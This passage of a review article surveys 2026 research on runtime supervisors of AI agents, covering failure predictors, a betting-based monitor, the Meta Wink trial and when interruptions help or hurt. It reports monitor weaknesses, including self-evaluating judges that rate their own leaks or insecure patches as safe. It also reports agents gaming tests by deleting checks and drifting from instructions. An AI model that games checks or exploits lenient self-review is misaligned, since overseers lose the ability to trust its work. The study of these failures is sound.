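| Score based on | All pairs | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
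|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often other models fail the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Which model is running | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Text of the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

A predictor that recognised bad runs would score above 0.5 in both of the last columns. The text-based predictor scored below 0.5 when the stronger model had failed. It seems to have learned each model's style and scored each run by how often that model fails. Adding its score to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity lowered the pooled AUROC by 0.001. The change was statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions of the test.

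This isn't because bad runs are rare. In a separate dataset, two older Llama models attempted each issue at least four times, and 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same issue. Restarting could fix many of these failures if the flags identified the right ones.

Shi and Assunção use a made-up example to show how a monitor can flag the failures that a restart is least likely to fix. In the example, an agent solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. In 100 runs, it fails on 5 easy issues and 45 hard ones. A monitor that only recognises hard issues flags the 45 hard failures, where a restart would work 10% of the time, and misses the 5 easy ones, where it would work 90% of the time.

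The predictors were also small. The largest was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the rest were simple models based on word frequencies. A more capable supervisor might do better, but a high pooled AUROC alone would not show that it does.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A controller that rewinds a run must determine how far back to go. Naagarajan and Streif tested how well different methods could identify the decisive step in failed τ-bench runs. On three sets of runs by Llama models, always choosing the last step matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This rule beat every other method they tested on those sets, including GPT-4o as a judge.

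The rule did so well because most of the agents had given up too early, often by passing the customer to a human, and had done nothing irreversible. Such a run has no wrong action to label, so the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

To find failures with a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. The decisive step was the one after which they no longer could. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. On a set of 38 failures with a step confirmed this way, the best rule based on position alone picked the decisive step 44.2% of the time, while a random guess would have picked it 42.5%. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps.

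The 38 failures are too few to show which method is best at finding a real decisive step. The judges also scored low partly because they interpreted the question differently, tending to name an early cause instead of the point of giving up. With the labelling rule explained in its prompt, another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, improved from 41% to 85% accuracy on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Both improved scores were still below the rule's.

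Language models beat the best positional rule at finding the first mistake in written solutions to maths problems, where that mistake often comes early or in the middle. Two judges found it in 28% to 52% of solutions, depending on the judge and the problem set, compared with 18% to 23% for the rule. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds that rule.

In most of the failures in the data, a controller would have nothing to rewind, and the agent could still have completed the task. A message sending the agent back to work, as in AgentTether, would suit these failures better than rewinding.

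### Evidence as a bet

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the build-up of false alarms over repeated checks. After each step, its monitor, LeBet, records a 1 if certain warning signs are present and a 0 if not. A single 1 is weak evidence, because good runs also contain errors and repeated actions. LeBet therefore combines the results into a running measure of evidence and intervenes only when this measure becomes large.

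The method treats each step as a bet against the hypothesis that the run needs no intervention. Under this hypothesis, warning signs appear in no more than a share $p$ of steps. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and after step $t$ has

$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}, \qquad E_0 = 1,$$

where $X_t$ is the 1 or 0 for that step and $\lambda$, a positive number, sets the size of the bet. The controller intervenes when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Chen and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$, so the threshold was 100.

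If warning signs appear with probability exactly $p$ at each step, the bet is fair, because the numerator's average equals the denominator. Someone who starts with one unit, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. The limit on false alarms therefore holds for the whole run, however many checks it includes.

In the experiment, $p$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ about 0.328. A step with warning signs multiplied the evidence by about 1.065, and a step without them by about 0.768. A short run might begin like this:

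| Step | Warning signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.065 |
| 2 | yes | 1.135 |
| 3 | no | 0.872 |
| 4 | yes | 0.929 |

One quiet step cancels about four steps with warning signs. If every step has warning signs, the evidence passes 100 at step 73.

Chen and colleagues learned the warning signs from past runs. A language model proposed conditions such as tool errors, repeated actions and long stretches without an edit, which they expanded into 5,356 variants. A search program then looked for the combination that best separated successful runs from failed ones. It produced seven rules, and meeting any one of them counts as a warning. One requires at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another applies when the agent had made fewer than three edits by the point eight steps before the current one.

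LeBet was tested on SWE-bench Lite with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the agent. The experiment used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation, and the controller could stop a run from step 50 onwards.

| | Runs that would have failed | Runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 29 | 3 |
| Allowed to finish | 69 | 19 |
| Total | 98 | 22 |

LeBet stopped 29.6% of the runs that would have failed and 13.6% of those that would have succeeded, which saved 34.5% of the tokens. Of the runs that finished, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, but the number solved per token rose by about 32%. The test didn't compare LeBet with a simple step limit, which might have saved a similar number of tokens.

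Of the 32 stops, 29 (91%) were correct. But the agent failed 82% of the tasks, so stopping 32 runs at random would have caught about 26 failures. The difference of three could be due to chance. If LeBet had the same catch and false-alarm rates with an agent that failed 20% of its tasks, about 35% of LeBet's stops would be correct.

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to good runs in which warning signs stay at or below the assumed level, so the measured rate of 13.6% does not necessarily contradict it. The settings allow up to 10% of good runs to break this condition, and the full guarantee adds a further margin because the rules come from limited data. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so it may not hold after the agent is changed. The evaluation included only 22 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

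The rules in Chen and colleagues' monitor can't always distinguish a run that would fail from one that would succeed. The monitor stopped two of the runs at step 73 with exactly the same evidence, because both had warning signs at every step. In one, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had changed the right setting by step 19 and was running tests and looking through documentation, and the run would have succeeded.

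### Judges that favour their own work

When a supervisor runs on the same model as the agent, it may judge the agent's work too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing ten models the same actions in different places. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in the same reply.

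In a coding test, the models' ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch was presented in a new conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same reply as the rating. The ratings rose mainly for the models' incorrect patches, which are the ones a supervisor needs to catch.

Some shifts were extreme. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

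Telling a model that it had written the patch hardly affected its rating. The bias was much weaker when another model had written the patch in the model's previous turn, so a developer who tests a monitor on stored examples can miss the bias. In the coding test, the AUROC on another model's patches was 0.99 even in the positions that produced the bias. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

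Putting the record into a new context, as a separate supervisor normally does, is a simple remedy. A developer might be tempted to ask the agent a follow-up question instead, because this is easy to build and can reuse computation already done. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so the size of the bias in runs of many hours is unknown.

A judge may prefer text from its own model even when it reads that text in a new context. This tendency is called self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it persists when judges grade against a list of specific criteria, including on coding problems, and that it was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own. In a test of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Changing supervisors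 may not be enough if the new one is closely related to the agent's model, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

Self-preference is hard to measure, though, because a model that gets a question wrong may accept the same wrong answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

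The evidence that LLM judges favour their own output is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer, so that differences in quality could not distort the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled as the judge's own or another's, the judges raised or lowered their scores accordingly, even if the label was false.

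This differs from the small effect of stated authorship in Khullar and colleagues' tests. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each answer even reduced the bias by about 8%. The tasks were very different, which may explain the disagreement. Leaving the agent's identity out of the supervisor's prompt has little downside, but it may not remove the bias.

### Reading more than the actions

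A supervisor can judge an agent by its actions alone or also read the reasoning it writes between them. The reasoning could reveal a problem earlier. For example, if an agent writes that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the check, the supervisor can object before the edit, which might otherwise look like ordinary work.

There is little evidence here on how much reading the agent's reasoning helps a monitor. The predictors in Shi and Assunção's study used the agents' reasoning as well as their commands and results, but adding them to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction. One of LeBet's seven rules checks for eight steps in a row in which the agent's text matches a pattern for difficulty. This rule was active in the run with the impossible edit, where the agent kept writing that it would try a different approach and then repeated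 the same edit. Neither study ran the same monitor with and without the agent's reasoning, so neither measured its contribution.

Even the full transcript may not show whether a run failed when the outcome is recorded only in a database, as with the flight booking described earlier. Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-Small-24B to judge whether 660 customer-service runs had failed, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Scoring the runs by the probability it gave to "failed" produced an AUROC of 0.433, no better than guessing, while scoring them by transcript length alone produced 0.640. A successful run in these tasks can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. The test used one older model with one prompt, so another judge, or one that could check the database, might do better.

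The strongest single signal in that test came from the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far each run's activations were from those of successful runs, which gave an AUROC of 0.787. Operators can do this only with models whose activations they can access. The figure also pools runs of different tasks, so it may partly reflect how hard each task was. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used activations from early in coding runs to compare attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was only about 0.51.

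## What interruption does to the monitored agent

A supervisor can correctly flag an error without improving the run. The agent might have fixed the error without help, or it might fail despite the warning. Tests on recorded runs can't show how an agent responds to a flag.

### Recoveries and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of interrupting by running each task twice, once with the agent alone and once with a supervisor that can intervene. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

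| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds without intervention | Disruption | No change |

Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails alone. The *recovery rate* $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention. The *disruption rate* $d$ is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is then

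$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The first term is the share of all tasks that the supervisor rescues, and the second is the share that it spoils. The two are equal when $p\,r = (1-p)\,d$, which gives the break-even failure rate

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Intervention helps only if the agent, working alone, fails more often than the break-even rate. When $r$ and $d$ are equal, that rate is 50%, so the supervisor harms any agent that succeeds at more than half of its tasks.

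Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household robot tasks. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and failed 89% of the tasks alone. With intervention, 12% of its failures became successes and 56% of its successes became failures. Intervention still helped, because there were so many more failures than successes:

$$p^* = \frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 0.82, \qquad \Delta = 0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045.$$

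The gain was about 4.5 percentage points. Now suppose that $r$ and $d$ stayed the same but the agent failed only 43% of its tasks, as it did on the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA:

$$\Delta = 0.43 \times 0.12 - 0.57 \times 0.56 \approx -0.27.$$

The same supervisor would then lower the agent's score by about 27 points. The actual drop on HotPotQA was only 2.3 to 7.3 points, because $r$ and $d$ also changed with the tasks. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, the supervised agent solved 7 of the 42 it had failed alone ($r \approx 0.17$) and failed 11 of the 58 it had solved alone ($d \approx 0.19$), a net loss of 4 tasks.

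Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot with 50 to 100 tasks before switching a supervisor on, and leaving the supervisor off if $p$ is below $p^*$. For the pilot's own tasks, this is the same as checking whether the success rate went up. The formula also estimates what would happen if the agent's failure rate changed, but that estimate depends on $r$ and $d$ staying the same. A small pilot also measures $d$ poorly when successes are rare. In 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent had only about five successes that interruption could turn into failures.

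### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

The supervisor in these experiments was a *critic*, a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters trained to predict whether a run would fail. It output a probability without an explanation. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 samples from tasks that were not in its training data.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the controller used either a *rollback* or a *warning*. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. A warning left the action in place but told the agent that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure". The controller could intervene up to three times per task, and the agent could take at most 15 actions.

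Vasudev and colleagues tested three agent models on 30 GAIA tasks, 202 ALFWorld tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the critic, one with its original probabilities and one with probabilities corrected for overconfidence.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone | With rollback | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
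| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3–54.7% | 49.7–51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7–70.3% | 66.7–67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0–38.5% | 34.7–36.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2–14.5% | 8.9–10.0% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–27.8% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3–16.7% | 12.2–14.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–7.9% | 7.8–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0–15.8% | 13.4–15.3% |
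| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.8–16.6% | 15.3–16.5% |

No version of the supervisor beat the unsupervised agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. With 30 GAIA tasks, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so only MiniMax's losses on GAIA are clear. On ALFWorld, the supervisor produced small gains and small losses. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen with warnings, was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but smaller than the roughly 4 points the test could reliably detect. On HotPotQA, rollback hurt performance slightly less than warnings did with all three models.

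These losses are less surprising given how often the critic raised false alarms. On the 100 HotPotQA tasks described above, it triggered at least three interventions in 78, although the agent alone had failed only 42. It therefore raised false alarms on at least 36 of the 58 tasks the agent had solved alone. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 pools steps from different tasks, so it may partly reflect how hard each task was, like the pooled scores that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. A 14-billion-parameter critic scored no better, at 0.93, which the researchers attribute to the limited variety of their training data.

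In tests with Qwen on HotPotQA that compared several rules for when to roll back, interrupting at random worked nearly as well as following the critic.

| Rule for rollback | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic would, ignoring its judgement | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's probability exceeds 60% | 51.0% |
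| When the critic's probability exceeds 70% | 54.0% |

Letting the critic time the interruptions raised the score by only 2 points over the same number of interruptions timed without it. That difference may be noise, since the same critic settings gave 54.7% in the main experiment.

Nearly all of the harm came at the start of the runs. In every disrupted run that the researchers analysed, the agent working alone had solved the task within its first two steps. In one example, the task was to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic flagged it and the agent started searching. The critic then flagged the search, and the run ended after 18 steps without an answer.

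This kind of chain reaction explains much of MiniMax's collapse. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The correction for overconfidence cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM but barely changed them for MiniMax (2.78 to 2.71).

Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. That seems sensible for questions an agent can often answer at once, but it may not suit longer tasks. When they allowed interventions only late in ALFWorld runs, Qwen's gain disappeared. It solved 5.8% of the tasks both without intervention and with late warnings, and 4.3% with late rollbacks.

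### How much perfect prediction could add

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so the disruption rate would be zero and the formula would reduce to $\Delta = p\,r$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit for rollback on HotPotQA and compared it with running the agent twice and keeping the better result.

| Agent's model | Success alone | Perfect prediction of failure | Better of two full runs |
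|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even with perfect flags, the gain would be 4.0 to 7.7 points, because the agents failed most of the interrupted tasks anyway. Keeping the better of two runs appears to gain more, 6.7 to 11.0 points, but it requires a full second run and assumes a judge that always picks the better one.

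The last column also shows how much results vary by chance between runs. If taking the better of two runs raises Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%, then about 11 tasks in 100 fail on the first run and succeed on the second, and about as many do the opposite. Some recoveries and disruptions may therefore be due to chance rather than the supervisor. This variation tends to cancel out in the net change, but it makes both $r$ and $d$ look larger than they are.

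The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions are less reliable than its success rates. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, the counts show 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but the reported drop is 26 or 30 points. The rates calculated from these counts ($r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.35$ for MiniMax, $r = 0.25$ and $d = 0.15$ for GLM) still put the models in the right order.

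A better message might raise the ceiling by raising $r$. One test replaced the standard warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved on its own, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The model writing the explanation was no stronger than the agent, and it was responding to a flag that was often wrong. Cadence used a stronger monitor that told coding agents what to change, and it produced large gains, so the low ceiling here shouldn't be read as a limit on all supervisors.

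### Errors that agents fix by themselves

A supervisor can also correctly identify an error and still have no reason to step in. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover from errors without help. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered once the record showed that the agent had removed it or worked around it.

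In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and continued. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors in the dataset (52%).

| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Self-recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
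| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

GPT-5 worked on different tasks in a different program, so its low figure doesn't show that it is worse at recovering. The other three models can be compared directly on tasks where all of them made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of those errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. If newer models keep getting better at recovering, a growing share of correct flags will be about errors the agent would have recovered from on its own.

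Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks. Advice that takes a supervisor a few steps to deliver would therefore often arrive after the agent had recovered. But some recoveries took as many as 78 steps, and a timely hint could have saved most of that work.

Agents usually failed a task unless they recovered from every error in the run. They completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those on which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those on which they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues found that after one recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. If so, intervening early could keep an agent from learning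 a fix it could use later. The agents may instead be better at fixing some types of error than others.

To exploit self-recovery, a supervisor must predict well enough when an agent will recover from an error on its own. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF, which combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's judgement. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. On 238 test errors from the desktop and browser tasks, ReCoF was right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent's model, compared with 56% to 67% for always guessing the more common outcome.

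ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents didn't fix. When it predicted that an error would remain, it was right about 70% of the time, so roughly three in ten interventions based on those predictions would have been unnecessary. A working supervisor would probably do worse, because it has to find each error first, while ReCoF was given the location of each error.

The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether waiting leads to better results than stepping in, or whether advice would have helped the agents fix the 678 errors they left unresolved. Waiting is also a poor choice when the next action can't be undone, even if the agent is likely to notice its mistake afterwards.

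### Telling an agent that its finished work is wrong

Interrupting looks much more useful when the supervisor waits for the agent to finish and then reports the result of a test. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied this at Amazon in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 coding requests. Each chain is based on the real history of an open-source Python project. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and works on the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent isn't told the result, and the next request arrives whether or not the last one succeeded.

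One chain shows how a mistake can go unnoticed. Request 8 was to add three Python decorators, labels that change what a function does. Each had to turn a function into a command by itself. Request 9 was to let programmers combine them on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 decided there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote two of the decorators so they no longer worked alone. The test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

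The ten models in the study completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Much of this drop is expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. The agents made no mistakes in 39% of chains, and the 51% also includes chains in which they had repaired their mistakes by the end.

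Undetected mistakes also made later requests harder. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta gave the agent the same next request on its own faulty code and on the developers' correct code. The agents failed 22% to 29% of the requests on the faulty code and 6% to 14% on the correct code. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run were wrong almost as often as submissions in general (8.3% against 8.6%).

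Having a second model review the code would not have solved the problem. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. They could write and run their own tests, but on average they were right only 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

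These errors were harder to spot than those in most tests of reviewers, because the agent that made each one had already missed it. By contrast, when McAllister and colleagues planted bugs, a reviewer and a fixer undid nearly all of the damage. The three OpenAI models also accepted more of their own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than of those by other models (37% to 52%).

Cuadron and Gupta then tested how much a reliable check would help. After each failed request except the last, they sent the agent a message that external verification had failed, with an instruction to fix the code and submit it again. The message gave no hint of what was wrong. The agent had one attempt at the repair, in a new conversation, before the next request. The table shows six of the ten models and the average of all ten.

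| Model | Chains completed, no message | Chains completed, with message | Chains where a passing test broke, no message | Chains where a passing test broke, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
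| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Average of all ten | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

The average rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points, while the three OpenAI models gained between 1 and 4, which could be chance. Repairs also broke working code more often, probably because the agent was changing code it didn't remember writing.

The message itself lowered the failure rate. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which one conversation ran through the whole chain, the researchers also tried moving an agent to a new conversation on the same faulty code without telling it anything. This didn't lower the failure rate on the next request for any of the three models tested.

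Agents repaired many more failed requests when the message named the failing tests than when it only reported a failure. In the new-conversation version, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failed requests after the bare message and 44.5% when the message also named the tests. GPT-6.1 repaired 12.6% and 37.1%. Even after four rounds of the bare message, the two models had repaired only 28.8% and 14.4%. Cuadron and Gupta explain that repeating a rejection doesn't change what the agent believes about what it built, while naming a failing test gives it a new fact. The more specific message also led to more changes, and these repairs broke other passing tests about 12% of the time, compared with 7% and 5% after the bare message.

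### When the message is false

These results assume a supervisor that is always right. Cuadron and Gupta also tested one that sometimes rejects correct work. On 100 chains, the agent received the message after every request it failed and after a set share, chosen at random, of those it got right. Each chain ran as a single conversation and counted as complete only if every request passed after at most one repair.

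| Supervisor | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Never rejects correct work | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| Rejects 20% | 54% | 58% |
| Rejects 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Rejects 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Rejects 50% | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered scores by at most 2 points. Rejecting one in two removed most of the supervisor's benefit, but neither agent did worse than without a supervisor. After a false rejection, the agents nearly always edited the code, resubmitting it unchanged only about 1% of the time. (In a trial at Meta, described in the next section, agents ignored some of the guidance they received.) The edited code still passed the hidden tests about 98% of the time. The tests may have missed some damage, and the needless repairs used about a third of all model calls at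 the highest rejection rate.

These figures can go into the break-even formula if it counts submissions instead of whole runs. GPT-5.6 repaired 28.7% of its failed submissions after a true message and broke 1.4% of its correct ones after a false message, so

$$p^* = \frac{0.014}{0.287 + 0.014} \approx 0.05.$$

On these numbers, a supervisor could reject every submission and still break even when one in twenty was wrong, although an agent might react differently to a message it received every time. In the ALFWorld pilot, the break-even rate was 82%.

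### Why the results differ

The disruption rate depends on two separate things, which helps to explain the gap. With $f$ for the share of good runs that receive a false alarm, and $q$ for the share of those that the false alarm spoils,

$$d = f\,q.$$

On the 100 HotPotQA tasks, $f$ was at least 36 out of 58, or 62%. Since $d$ was 19%, $q$ could have been as high as 31%. In the single-conversation chains, a false rejection spoiled less than 2% of correct submissions. The comparison is rough, because most of the HotPotQA runs had three interruptions and each submission had one. Still, it suggests the critic did badly both because it was often wrong and because its mistakes were unusually harmful. Methods that control false alarms, such as LeBet, can lower $f$ but don't change $q$.

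Several features of the coding chains probably keep $q$ low. By the time the message arrives, the work is finished and saved, and the agent can run tests on it before changing anything. On HotPotQA, a rollback discards an answer the agent has just given. The agent often switches to a different approach and never returns to the right answer, even with many actions left. Some HotPotQA runs used up all their actions without giving an answer, whereas the coding agents had no limit on model calls. The coding agents also ran on much newer models than Qwen-3-8B or MiniMax-M2.1.

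Memory also seems to matter. When the coding agents had to respond to a false rejection in a new conversation, they broke a passing test 3.5% to 11.4% of the time, depending on the model and how often the supervisor was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of the same 100 chains with no supervisor, 76% with a perfect supervisor and 67% with one that rejected half of the model's correct work. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

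The safest way to apply these results is to choose when the supervisor interrupts based on the evidence it has. If it has a failing test, it can wait until the agent submits its work and then name the test. If it has only a prediction that the run will fail, interrupting early is risky and helps mainly with agents that usually fail. But if an action can't be undone, the supervisor has to judge it beforehand, even at the risk of disturbing a good run.

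## A randomised trial in production at Meta

Benchmark results may not carry over to everyday work, where engineers change their instructions during a session and step in when an agent goes wrong. The strongest evidence about supervision in everyday use comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for Meta's internal coding agent and a 15-day trial in which half of the traffic had the supervisor.

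Thousands of developers at Meta use the agent through an extension to the code editor VS Code. They ask it to explain, write or review code, and it can use many of Meta's internal tools.

### What developers disliked

Developers can mark a session with "like" or "dislike". Nanda and colleagues studied hundreds of disliked sessions to find out what had gone wrong and what might have helped. They sorted the problems into three classes:

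- *Specification drift*: the agent doesn't follow the user's instructions, or it makes changes that nobody requested.
- *Reasoning problems*: the agent is stuck in a loop. One sign is the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row.
- *Tool call failures*: the agent keeps calling tools with wrong or missing arguments, or carries on as if a failed call had worked.

Because the list comes from complaints, it is less likely to include faults that users don't mind or don't notice, such as a subtle bug in code that seems to work.

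To measure how common these problems were in ordinary sessions, the researchers prompted language models to read each trajectory and answer yes or no for each type of problem. They compared six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and required a precision of at least 80%, because later fixes would depend on the answers. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with examples of real complaints, did best in every category. The table shows how often this method found each problem in about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of use, and gives separate figures for two newer models.

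| Misbehaviour | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Infinite loops | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Tool call failures | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% | – | – |

The 29.2% is a rough estimate. If one in five of the flagged trajectories had no real problem, the confirmed share would be about 23%, but the classifiers also missed an unknown number of problems. Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got into loops more often, so a newer model did not remove the need for supervision. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and it is hard to tell from these mixed changes how often current agents misbehave.

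### From check to correction

In one session, a developer told the agent to review some code with the `review_code` tool in "thorough" mode. The agent instead started collecting the changes and reading the code itself.

At fixed intervals, the program around the agent sends Wink the trajectory so far, including the user's messages. Wink checks it against the list of misbehaviours and returns whether it found one, the type of problem, its reasoning and advice. The advice usually consists of dos and don'ts, which Wink writes using stored instructions for each type of problem. In this case, Wink reported that the agent had drifted from its instructions, and the advice named the right tool and settings.

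The agent keeps working in the meantime, and after each of its actions the program checks whether Wink has answered. If Wink has found a problem, the program inserts Wink's advice into the conversation, inside tags that label it a system reminder. The developer doesn't see the reminder, but the agent reads it before choosing its next action. Here the agent acknowledged the correction, ran the tool as requested and completed the task.

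Because the agent doesn't wait, the advice may refer to a situation that has passed. Suppose Wink receives the record after step 5 and needs as long as the agent takes for three more steps. In the notation used earlier, the trajectory becomes

$$\tau' = (u_1, \dots, u_5, u_6, u_7, u_8, g_5, u_9, \dots),$$

where $g_5$ is advice based only on the first five steps. The delay varies with the speed of both models, so nobody can predict where the advice will land. Wang and colleagues removed this source of variation by making the agent wait in their benchmark version of Wink.

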